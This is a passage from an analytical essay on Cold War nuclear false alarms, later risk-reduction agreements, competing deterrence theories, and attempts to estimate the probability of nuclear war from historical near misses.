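The changes after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best-documented case of a government correcting the fault behind a nuclear scare. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), matches each repair to its alarm. Test data had reached the live computers and caused the November 1979 alarm, so the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate building for testing. Hart and Goldwater report that the building began operating on 29 September 1980, less than eleven months after the alarm.

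After the June 1980 false alarm, engineers stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines and switched to a message that could not contain a number of missiles. They also gave NORAD's staff a display of what their computer was sending out, and added a program to check that each message matched the data behind it. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first. The new rule meant fewer false alerts but a slightly slower response to a real attack, the same tradeoff that Schelling had described with his radar operators.

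The repairs made the warning system less prone to faults that had already happened, but officials did not expect them to end false alerts. Brown, the defence secretary, had told Carter in June 1980 that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. He also advised him to expect another false alert and to rely on human safeguards when it came. The auditors thought the alarms of November and June had been preventable, but that a radar could again mistake a harmless object for a missile because no system can allow for every exception. False reports were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

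### Reagan's change of tone

On 16 January 1984, ten months after his "evil empire" speech, Reagan said on television that the United States and the Soviet Union had common interests, above all in avoiding war, and called for a better working relationship. He ended by imagining a Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain together and finding they had much the same hopes.

The speech came nine weeks after Able Archer ended. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events of that autumn had changed Reagan's mind, and his diary partly supports her. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them that nobody in Washington intended it. In the same entry he described discussing with his secretary of state, George Shultz, how to open channels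 to Moscow. In his 1990 memoir he recalled his surprise on learning that many Soviet officials really feared an American first strike.

These passages show that Reagan believed the Soviets were afraid and that he wanted to reassure them. They do not show that his belief came from reports on Able Archer, which the diary entry does not mention. The CIA was still playing down Soviet fear that December, and Casey's memorandum reached Reagan five months after the speech.

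Reagan had other reasons to think about nuclear war that autumn. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Some of the new policy also predated the scares. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) note in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that Reagan had proposed measures to build confidence with Moscow in November 1982 and suggested adding fax machines to the hotline in May 1983. Talks on the fax proposal opened in August, before the Korean airliner shootdown, Petrov's alarm and Able Archer. Reports of Soviet fear probably strengthened an inclination he already had.

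A change of tone addresses the assumption that each side reads the other's signals as intended, and it worked better once Moscow was making the same effort. National Security Archive's *The Reykjavik Summit 40 Years Later* (2026) covers the October 1986 meeting at which Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also came to see his own forces as others saw them. National Security Archive's *Transforming the Mission* (2026) quotes him asking the Politburo how Western governments could believe Soviet doctrine was defensive "when all this hangs over them".

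### Risk reduction centres and launch notices

The idea for the risk reduction centres also came before the scares of autumn 1983. Earlier that year a working group under two senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement, proposed that each side keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. In 1984 the senators sponsored a resolution urging Reagan to negotiate. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the crises of 1983 gave the plan momentum. The shooting down of the airliner may well have helped, since it was public, but Petrov's alarm did not become public until the 1990s, and what American intelligence knew about Able Archer was secret.

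The two governments signed the agreement on 15 September 1987. Nunn and Warner had wanted the centres to discuss doctrine and help manage crises, but their role was more modest, partly because Soviet negotiators insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The agreement set up an office in the State Department and another in the Soviet defence ministry to send each other notices in fixed formats. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages in its first year.

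The launch notification agreement of May 1988 gave the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres some of their most useful work. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any test of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched missile, including the launch area and the expected area of impact. This covers launches like the Soviet exercise of March 1980 and the test from Vandenberg during the Cuban crisis, though no document has come to light that links the agreement to either. Warning crews who know that a launch is coming have much less reason to fear it is an attack, and this helps prevent false alarms as much as better radar does.

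Gottemoeller and Zhukov offer two cases to show what the centres can do. On 11 September 2001, when American forces went to DEFCON 3 and the Pentagon's link was down, the State Department used its centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. The other case is Norway's 1995 rocket launch. Norway sent notice of it to the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The Russian centre was in the defence ministry, so a notice sent there would have had a better chance of reaching them. Both cases are plausible, though Russia had little reason to suspect an American attack on the morning of 11 September.

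### The bombers stand down

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers off ground alert, which had kept some crews waiting beside loaded planes since 1957. Bush also withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons from overseas, and on 5 October Gorbachev announced similar steps, including taking Soviet bombers off alert.

The breakup of the Soviet Union, not the false alarms, explains the timing of the 1991 bomber stand-down. Hardliners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Bush wanted Moscow to secure its smaller nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. The stand-down still removed one way in which a computer fault could set nuclear-armed aircraft moving, a danger that had been clear since a chip failed in 1980.

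### Whether secure forces did the work

A follower of Wohlstetter could accept this history and still give most of the credit to secure retaliatory forces. Kennedy and Khrushchev got through the 1962 crisis without a hotline, and submarines at sea gave American officers time to check the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Governments also agreed to these safeguards because each knew it could not win a nuclear war, so the agreements may be a result of deterrence more than a separate source of peace. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented an accidental war, and the same is true of the hotline.

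Agreements are also less durable than submarines. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. That month the two governments agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021 (Associated Press, 2026). The simpler arrangements have lasted better. Both sides kept exchanging launch notices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

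The case for secure forces explains well why leaders do not choose to attack, but it explains less about what happens without their choosing. A submarine in the Atlantic does not stop an officer in Europe from firing a weapon against orders, or keep two destroyers from colliding. The United States had a secure second strike in June 1980, but its bomber crews still started their engines because the bombers could not survive an attack on the ground. Governments also had to build and pay for secure forces, as Wohlstetter had insisted. Mutual vulnerability gave both sides a reason to avoid war, but they still needed submarines that could survive, locks on weapons, and agreed ways of explaining their actions to each other. Bush's order to take bombers off alert depended on several of these safeguards. It made the bombers easier to destroy in a surprise attack, which he could accept because the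 submarines were safe and he no longer expected Moscow to try one.

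## How deterrence theorists answered the evidence

By the 1990s deterrence theorists had to explain why nuclear peace had lasted despite the mistakes and lapses of control documented in the archives. Some still assumed that leaders are rational, but no longer that they know how much their rivals care. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought peace required very little rationality. Others turned to psychology because they thought the models had left out the person making the decisions. Each approach can plausibly explain the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but Achen and Snidal had already warned that such explanations are easy to write. It is harder to find one that some document could have contradicted.

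### Rational players in real danger

Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, started from Schelling's idea that a state can threaten to stay in a crisis that may get out of hand, even though it would never choose a nuclear war. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of nuclear attack it would accept in order to prevail. Suppose that winning is worth w, submitting costs s and disaster costs d. The calculation in the first worked example then becomes a general formula:

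R = (w + s) / (w + d).

For the leader in that example, it gives the same limit as before, about 2%.

If both sides knew each other's resolve, or even just which of them was more resolute, there would be no crisis. The less resolute state would know that it must eventually give way, so it would do so at the start rather than run a risk for nothing. A crisis therefore requires each state to think it is probably the more resolute one. While neither yields, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought, until one gives way or events get out of control.

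Powell compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk at which the lower bidder quits. If one government would back down at a 3% risk of war and the other at 1%, the first wins and both run a 1% risk.

A rational leader will usually stop well short of her resolve. In an invented example, a leader values winning at 10, yielding at −10 and nuclear war at −190, so her resolve is 20/200, or 10%. She thinks her rival is equally likely to be a bluffer who will quit when the risk reaches 1% or a determined man who will hold on until it reaches 20%.

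| Her plan | Value against the bluffer | Value against the determined rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield at once | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Hold on until just past 1% | 8 | −11.8 | −1.9 |
| Hold on until 10% | 8 | −28 | −10 |

A rival that has not yielded once the risk passes 1% must be the determined one, so holding on longer adds danger with no chance of winning. In Powell's own calculation, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose resolve is 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%. The danger is greatest when nobody can tell which side is more determined, and falls when one side clearly is.

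Powell drew two conclusions that answer the critics of the 1980s. First, rational deterrence theory does not predict that deterrence always works, so a failure does not refute it. Second, brinkmanship does not require bold leaders, since every player in the model would rather not raise the risk. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that officials thought war could start without anyone choosing it, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

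Like Ellsberg's idea of critical risk, the model roughly fits how Khrushchev changed his terms between 27 and 28 October. But the outcome of the crisis cannot test it, because the usual evidence of a leader's resolve is whether he yielded. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, had even shown that the more resolute state may lose, so a victory for either leader would have been consistent with the theory.

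The documents are a better test of the model's assumptions, and several of those assumptions fit the record poorly. In the simple version, a crisis ends when one side submits or disaster strikes, but Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with a trade. The size of the risk is a more serious problem. If Kennedy really thought the chance of war was one in three, he was running more than twenty times the risk in Powell's example, and far more than the leader in the first worked example should accept.

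The players in Powell's model are also unsure of each other's resolve, but they know how fast the danger is growing. Powell cites game theorist Barry Nalebuff's result that if crises become dangerous more quickly, the players quit sooner and run the same total risk. Kennedy could not adjust in this way for the nuclear torpedo on B-59 because he did not know it was there.

The players must also know their own resolve. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) argues that leaders sometimes discover what they prefer only when they act. Kennedy may not have known his own preference on the evening of 27 October. If Rusk's account is right, Kennedy had prepared a way to accept a public trade over Turkey, but this did not commit him to using it.

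Later work has relaxed some of these simplifications. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time. Powell's later model assumes that using more military force helps a state to win but also raises the risk of nuclear war. It predicts that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. This prediction is easier to check, because the ExCom papers record which kinds of force Kennedy considered. His choice of a blockade over an air strike fits the prediction, but it also fits Allison's explanations from organizational routine and bureaucratic politics. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) applies similar reasoning to conventional armies, and finds that the risk of inadvertent escalation may require a state to spend either more or less on them.

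### Threats that hurt and threats worth carrying out

Zagare and Kilgour blamed much of deterrence theory's trouble on the game of Chicken. Zagare complains in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that theorists who use Chicken must treat the same players as rational when a threat deters them and irrational when they threaten to destroy both sides. In the theory he built with Kilgour, players must make a rational choice at every point in the game, including points they never reach, which rules out empty threats.

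In the theory, a threat is capable if the target would rather keep the status quo than have it carried out, and credible if the state making it would rather carry it out than give in. In the simplest game, a Challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, a Defender decides whether to concede or resist, and if the Defender resists, the Challenger decides whether to back down or fight. Theorists solve the game by working backwards from the last choice.

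| Case | Challenger's order, best to worst | Defender's order, best to worst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger would rather fight than accept the status quo | Defender concedes, war, status quo, backing down | Status quo, Challenger backs down, war, conceding | War |
| Both fear war most | Defender concedes, status quo, backing down, war | Status quo, Challenger backs down, conceding, war | Status quo |
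| Only the Defender fears war most | Defender concedes, status quo, war, backing down | Status quo, Challenger backs down, conceding, war | Defender concedes |

When both sides fear war more than any other outcome, the Challenger knows he would back down in the end. The Defender knows it too and would resist, so the Challenger makes no demand. Deterrence holds although neither side has a credible threat. When only the Defender fears war most, he expects the Challenger to fight and gives way, so the Challenger makes the demand. Zagare concludes that deterrence needs a capable threat but may fail even when the threat is also credible. He thinks earlier theorists focused too much on the defender's threats and too little on how much the challenger disliked the status quo. Lebow and Stein, who rejected rational models, had made much the same complaint about American policy towards Khrushchev.

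If we treat Khrushchev as the Challenger in the game, we have to explain why he sent missiles to Cuba that he later withdrew. His words to the Presidium on 25 October suggest that war was his worst outcome. If he and Kennedy had each known how the other ranked the outcomes, Khrushchev would have foreseen the retreat and would not have sent the missiles. He must therefore have expected Kennedy to concede, or expected him to believe that Moscow would fight. His plan to install the missiles secretly fits this.

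If a note from May 1962 showed that Khrushchev expected Kennedy to resist, and expected to withdraw the missiles himself, it would contradict this explanation. A defender of the theory might answer that Khrushchev had wanted the promise not to invade Cuba all along, and so preferred withdrawing the missiles in exchange for it to the status quo. But if theorists can revise the preferences they attribute to a leader after learning what he did, their model can fit any behavior.

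In *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, Zagare (2013) concedes that his definition of rationality, under which people act to further their goals as they see them, is a tautology, "albeit a most useful one". A leader whose goals are wrong-headed or driven by emotion, or who relies on false information, still counts as rational. The theory can therefore be tested only if someone first establishes the leader's preferences from evidence other than the choice it is meant to explain. The Presidium notes supply some of that evidence for Khrushchev and, on the whole, support Zagare's approach. But they also show that he dismissed warnings from his colleagues, and the model starts from his mistaken belief without explaining it.

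### A few warheads

Waltz's explanation needs much less information about leaders. He argued that a small nuclear force is enough to deter if some of it might survive an attack, because even a foolish or badly informed leader can see that losing a few cities would outweigh almost any gain. According to Zagare, Waltz thought that the chance of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero" as war becomes more destructive, and that the great powers went to war in 1914 because their leaders expected small losses. On this view, leaders can misjudge risks by a few percentage points as long as they don't make an enormous mistake about how destructive nuclear war would be.

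Even one bomb would do great harm. Powell cites the physicist Steve Fetter's estimate that a 20-kiloton weapon dropped on a thinly populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000. He also quotes Bundy's 1969 remark that a decision that brought even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder".

The record of the Cuban crisis supports this part of Waltz's argument, and Brodie's similar claim, better than it supports any of the detailed models. But fear of nuclear war did not stop Khrushchev from sending the missiles, and Waltz's theory explains little about why a crisis begins or who yields. Zagare objects that it also fails to explain the 1950s, when the United States could have struck the Soviet Union and suffered much less than it would have later, but did not. Waltz acknowledged that difficulty. Theorists of this school thought accidental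 war was the main remaining danger, so they largely set aside the problems Sagan had studied.

Only a nuclear war between two nuclear states would refute Waltz outright, but the archives could have weakened his case, for example if they held minutes showing that a government thought a nuclear war was worth fighting. The closest evidence is Castro's letter and the Warsaw Pact's writings on a massed first strike. But Castro did not control the missiles, and the Warsaw Pact planners assumed that a nuclear war was about to start anyway.

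### Anger, fear and disobedience

Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott think the models get the relationship between chance and choice wrong. Schelling put the risk outside the leader's control. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott reply that after almost any accident a leader still has to decide whether to fire. Schelling pictured two climbers roped together near a cliff edge. In their version, a climber who slips will probably land on a ledge and must then decide whether to climb back or jump. The other climber fears that the one who slipped may jump out of rage, panic or a misunderstanding.

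Pauly and McDermott describe three sources of this danger: accidents, a leader's loss of self-control, and people the leader cannot control. Psychological research suggests that anger makes people take more risks and expect to win, while fear makes them more cautious. People at the top of a hierarchy tend to overrate their control over events. Following Jervis, Pauly and McDermott add that leaders think the enemy government is more united than it is.

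Their best evidence against deliberate brinkmanship comes from Richard Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to believe that he was angry enough to do anything. In October 1969 eighteen B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace and circled nearby. Nixon also told Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was "out of control". North Vietnam did not give in. Nguyen Co Thach, an aide to Hanoi's chief negotiator, later explained that Nixon's threats grew weaker as he withdrew his troops. The North Vietnamese saw a calculating man pretending to be mad. Even if they had believed him, they might have refused, because a madman may attack whether or not they concede.

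Several events of October 1962 fit this account, including Kennedy's restraint after Anderson's U-2 was shot down and Savitsky's probable outburst on B-59. But Pauly and McDermott chose their cases as illustrations, and examples can be found for either side. They mention Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bombers in the Second World War. In September 1944 his superior told him to concentrate on German oil and transport, yet in October only 6% of his bomb tonnage went to oil. But Pliyev, who held far more destructive weapons in Cuba, obeyed Moscow's orders about them.

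The claim that fear makes leaders cautious is the easiest part to test against documents, and the results are mixed. A frightened Khrushchev was ready to withdraw the missiles on 25 October, but three nights earlier a frightened Presidium had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons. Fear can also motivate a first strike, as in Schelling's model of surprise attack. To test the psychological account properly, a historian would have to judge a leader's mood from the minutes without knowing what he did next.

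The theory also has to allow for differences between individuals. McDermott (2026) argues that leaders' biases are common enough to undermine the usual assumptions about rationality and strategic stability, and recommends ways to improve decisions in governments with a dominant leader. Khrushchev led such a government. McDermott's approach explains his belief that palm trees would hide the missiles in Cuba better than Zagare's does, because it addresses why nobody corrected him.

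### Whether American superiority decided the Cuban crisis

These theories disagree about whether the American nuclear lead mattered in the Cuban missile crisis. McNamara later estimated that the United States had about seventeen times as many long-range nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962. If Waltz is right, the lead should hardly have mattered, because a few Soviet warheads were enough to deter Kennedy. In Powell's formula, the lead matters if it reduces the damage a state expects to suffer. Halving that damage from 1,000 to 500 in the first worked example raises the highest risk of war the leader will accept from 2% to 3.9%. That is still a small risk, but it could be enough to outlast a rival whose limit is 3%.

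The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) tested this idea with statistics. He argued that crises are contests of resolve, but that a state with the larger arsenal can accept more risk. He collected 52 observations of nuclear states in crises with one another, counting each side of a pairing separately. He used a probit regression, which estimates how several factors change the probability of an outcome, and accounted for conventional strength, second-strike capability and the stakes. States with larger arsenals were more likely to get what they wanted, and the effect was statistically significant.

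The result is fragile. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and called the finding "extremely unrobust" because it disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. Higgins also found that Kroenig had understated the uncertainty. This is unsurprising with so few crises, and the 52 observations contain less information than 52 separate crises would, because an outright win for one side of a pairing is a loss for the other. A Stimson Center commentary adds that conclusions about nuclear weapons rest on a handful of cases in which leaders really took risks, and that Kroenig's list also includes the crises in Congo and Angola.

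In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) asked a wider question, whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others at all. They studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to do something. Nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others, even after accounting for selection effects. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them to punish would badly damage a state's own interests. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, nuclear states succeeded in ten attempts, or 20%, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%.

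Ten successes at a 20% success rate means that the nuclear states made about fifty threats, again a small number. Success rates can also mislead because a strong state may demand more. If nuclear states demand a whole province and other states demand a border post, similar success rates would hide a large advantage for the nuclear states. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, Kyle Beardsley questioned whether some findings depend on arbitrary decisions about which state was the challenger, citing the Cuban crisis as an example. Lebow and Stein had pointed out the same ambiguity in that crisis.

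Kroenig's result and Sechser and Fuhrmann's could both be true, because Kroenig compared nuclear states with their nuclear rivals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with nonnuclear ones. Both studies also averaged over very different crises. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by how much either side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. When the gains are large and control is firm, leaders can escalate towards nuclear use step by step, and superiority may help. When control is weak, the crisis is closer to Schelling's brinkmanship if the gains are small, and to what Bell and Macdonald call a firestorm if they are large. The submarines and the stray U-2 suggest that Cuba was a crisis that leaders controlled badly.

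Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser think both camps have neglected how states get into crises. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time, and argued that a nuclear advantage should help mainly when a threat surprises the target, because a state that could have avoided the crisis has already taken the other side's arsenal into account. They repeat the argument in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026). The Cuban missile crisis is hard to fit into their argument. Khrushchev knew that the Americans had more weapons when he sent the missiles, but he had counted on secrecy, and Kennedy's demand on 22 October came before he was ready.

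The documents do not show that superiority decided the outcome. Kennedy had the larger arsenal and still gave up the missiles in Turkey to avoid a war. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, go further, saying that Kennedy concluded superiority was useless. They argue that its supporters confuse the weapons needed to deter an attack with those needed to extract concessions. The American lead may still have made Khrushchev more cautious. But when he told the Presidium that the Americans would fire back, his reasoning did not depend on which side had more warheads. American ships, aircraft and troops near Cuba would also have given him a reason to retreat even if the two arsenals had been equal.

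## Estimating how close nuclear war came

Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann had few cases to count, but there are no cases of a crisis ending in nuclear war, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This makes it hard to estimate how likely that outcome was. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* compares the problem with explaining the First World War. Historians have read millions of pages about that war and still disagree about its causes, so a thermonuclear war that never happened is even harder to explain. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 limits how high the risk could have been, but only loosely.

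### Seventy-seven quiet years

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. If the chance of nuclear war has been the same, p, in every year since then, the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.8%. Any constant yearly risk up to about 3.8% is therefore compatible with the record at the 95% confidence level.

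To say that there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3.8%, we would also need a view of how likely each level of risk was before we looked at the record.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so it is weak evidence for choosing between the two. Yet a 0.1% risk makes war unlikely in the next century, while a 1% risk makes it more likely than not.

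The calculation assumes that the risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others. The risk was higher in October 1962 than in most other months, but allowing for this changes the estimate little. If 1962 alone had carried a one-in-three chance of war, the ceiling for each of the other 76 years would fall only from 3.8% to 3.4%. A bigger problem is that governments responded to scares with hotlines, locks and repairs, so today's risk may be well below the historical average, or above it if relations are worse or the technology has changed. The record is also less informative than it looks, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count the years. Most of the wars that might have started since 1949 would have left many survivors, though, so this correction is probably small.

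### Counting near misses

Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, thinks that near misses contain information that a count of years without nuclear war leaves out. A near miss is an episode that could have led to nuclear use if some detail had gone differently. If a coin has landed heads on every toss but once wobbled on its edge before falling, we know more about the chance of tails than we could learn from the results alone. Engineers reason this way about nuclear reactors when they break a possible accident into a series of failures and estimate from maintenance records how often each one happens. But Hellman notes that a crisis can be serious to any degree, whereas a cooling pump either works or has failed.

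The overall risk depends heavily on that degree. Suppose there have been ten near misses. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If each had a 5% chance, it is about 40%. All ten would end peacefully 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, so the peaceful record does little to show which estimate is closer. At the 95% confidence level, it rules out only chances above 26% per near miss.

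The episodes were not equally dangerous. If nine of them each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war and the Cuban crisis had a one in three chance, the chance of at least one war was 39%, nearly the same as for ten episodes at 5% each. The estimate then depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the Cuban crisis was.

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) described 14 routes to nuclear war and collected 60 historical incidents, but chose not to calculate a probability. They thought a calculation would take considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong, because experts disagree about how close each incident came to nuclear war. One of their examples is the conflicting accounts of the submarine B-59. A longer list of incidents would not solve the problem, because most of the additions would be minor and researchers would still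 have to judge how close each one came.

### A model of war by mistake

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, did produce a number, for one kind of war only. In an inadvertent war, as they define it, a government wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their model has four main steps:

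1. False alarms occur at random, at the rates that the American warning system recorded from 1977 to 1983. That was between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, not counting routine ones, and either no threat assessment conferences or two.
2. Some alarms reach the national leader. In calm times this requires a threat assessment conference that officers then raise to a missile attack conference. During a crisis, a lesser alarm that nobody can explain in time may be enough.
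3. A crisis between Washington and Moscow happens about once in fifty years, with a range from never to three times, and lasts 13 to 30 days.
4. A leader who receives the alarm launches missiles with some probability.

Barrett and colleagues multiplied the rates and probabilities along each path and added up the results. They also included false alarms caused by a terrorist nuclear attack, which added little. Since they were unsure of nearly every input, they ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing every input from a range.

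| Assumption | Median yearly risk | Mean yearly risk | Range of the middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might do so only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first row, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. The fourth step is the weakest because only one known false alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, led a leader to consider an immediate launch, and Yeltsin did not launch. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases on record. After n alarms without a launch, this method gives an average launch probability of 1/(n + 2), or one in three after a single alarm. Someone who thinks Yeltsin was never going to launch would use a much smaller probability and get a much smaller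 risk of war.

Under the same method, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because it also leaves fewer harmless alarms as evidence that officers handle them well.

There is better support for treating a false alarm as more dangerous in a crisis than in calm. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied command systems. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the political situation, and positive signs from any two of them justified high confidence that an attack was under way. The Bayes calculation does make an alarm more credible in a crisis. But under the rule Blair described, the political intelligence would already have been positive, so a single faulty sensor could have given officers high confidence without confirmation from a second.

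Barrett and colleagues checked their estimates against the same kind of limit used for the 77 quiet years. They assumed that the warning systems had worked in much the same way since 1975, so 37 years without a war gives a ceiling of 8% a year. Their estimates fall below it, but they admit that many readers will find 8% too high for the test to be very useful. They think some of their inputs are too high, but the model also omits many ways a war could start. It would not have covered B-59 or Pliyev's tactical warheads, because nobody in either case was reacting to a warning system.

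They advise readers to trust the trends in the estimates more than the estimates themselves. For example, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. An error in the estimated chance that a leader launches would affect both figures, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure alone.

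Hellman had earlier put the yearly risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1%. Barrett and colleagues took their frequency of crises from him, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, or 1.1% a year with a six-chamber revolver. He put the risk during the war at one game a year, or 17%. The first four years of the war passed without nuclear use, but even if he was right, there was a 48% chance of that.

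### Kennedy's odds and other people's

The most quoted figure is Kennedy's "between one out of three and even", which he gave after the crisis. The *Harvard Gazette* (2007), Harvard University's newspaper, later attributed the same odds to historians judging in hindsight, but mentioned no calculation behind them. Writers also disagree about which outcome the odds describe. Allison applied them to disaster, the *Gazette* to war, and the Belfer Center review of Plokhy's book to nuclear war. An American invasion of Cuba would have been a war, but it might have ended without a nuclear exchange.

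Kennedy's figure shows how great the danger looked to him, but he was badly placed to measure it because he knew about neither the nuclear torpedoes nor Malinovsky's orders. The figure is still valuable because it helps explain why he was willing to give up the missiles in Turkey and matches Khrushchev's statement that "we stood on the brink of war".

The outcome of the crisis cannot show whether Kennedy was right. If the risk of war was one in three, the chance of a peaceful end was two in three, and if the risk was one in 100, as Bundy guessed, that chance was 99 in 100. A peaceful end was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under Bundy's guess as under Kennedy's.

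Later officials have had the same difficulty. In autumn 2022, American intelligence agencies put the chance that President Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward for this figure and adds that the estimate seems to have prompted a campaign to warn Moscow. The Russians withdrew from the city that November before they were encircled, so the estimate cannot be tested.

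In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment also tested how far experts agree, asking 36 nuclear specialists, regional specialists and skilled forecasters to consider hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of moving from each stage of escalation to the next. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied a nuclear war after about eleven seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Specialists were no more or less pessimistic than forecasters. On average, participants gave a single route to all-out war a probability of 70% to 75%, but for every crisis the group chose at least five different routes.

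Some of the disagreement is harmless, since nobody would act differently on one chance in ten billion than on one in a quadrillion. But forecasters normally improve by comparing many predictions with what happened, and they cannot do that for nuclear war. Neither could Kennedy and Khrushchev. Brinkmanship, as in the first worked example, requires a leader to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk during a crisis, and nobody has since managed to do so even with access to the archives.

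### Luck or control

There are two main explanations for why the near misses ended well. Weiner (2023) describes the usual one as a belief that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that level-headed people and technical safeguards tend to prevent the worst when something goes wrong. The other is that the near misses ended well largely by coincidence.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas is the best-known defender of the second view. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that people are overconfident about how far anyone can control a nuclear crisis, and that this overconfidence is dangerous. Hindsight adds to it, because once a crisis has ended peacefully, whatever came just before the end looks like the thing that was supposed to prevent a war. *Too Close for Comfort*, which Pelopidas wrote with three colleagues for the British policy institute Chatham House, draws on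 declassified documents and interviews to argue that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". They found that individuals averted disaster on several occasions, often by ignoring protocol.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In *“On the brink”—really?* (2017), he reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful and responsible, and that none of the episodes had come very close to nuclear war.

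Both sides accept that somebody usually behaved sensibly, but they disagree about whether another person in the same position would have done the same. Tertrais's case is stronger if different people facing similar problems made similar choices, or if several independent safeguards remained to keep an error from leading to nuclear use. Pelopidas's is stronger if the outcome depended on something nobody had planned.

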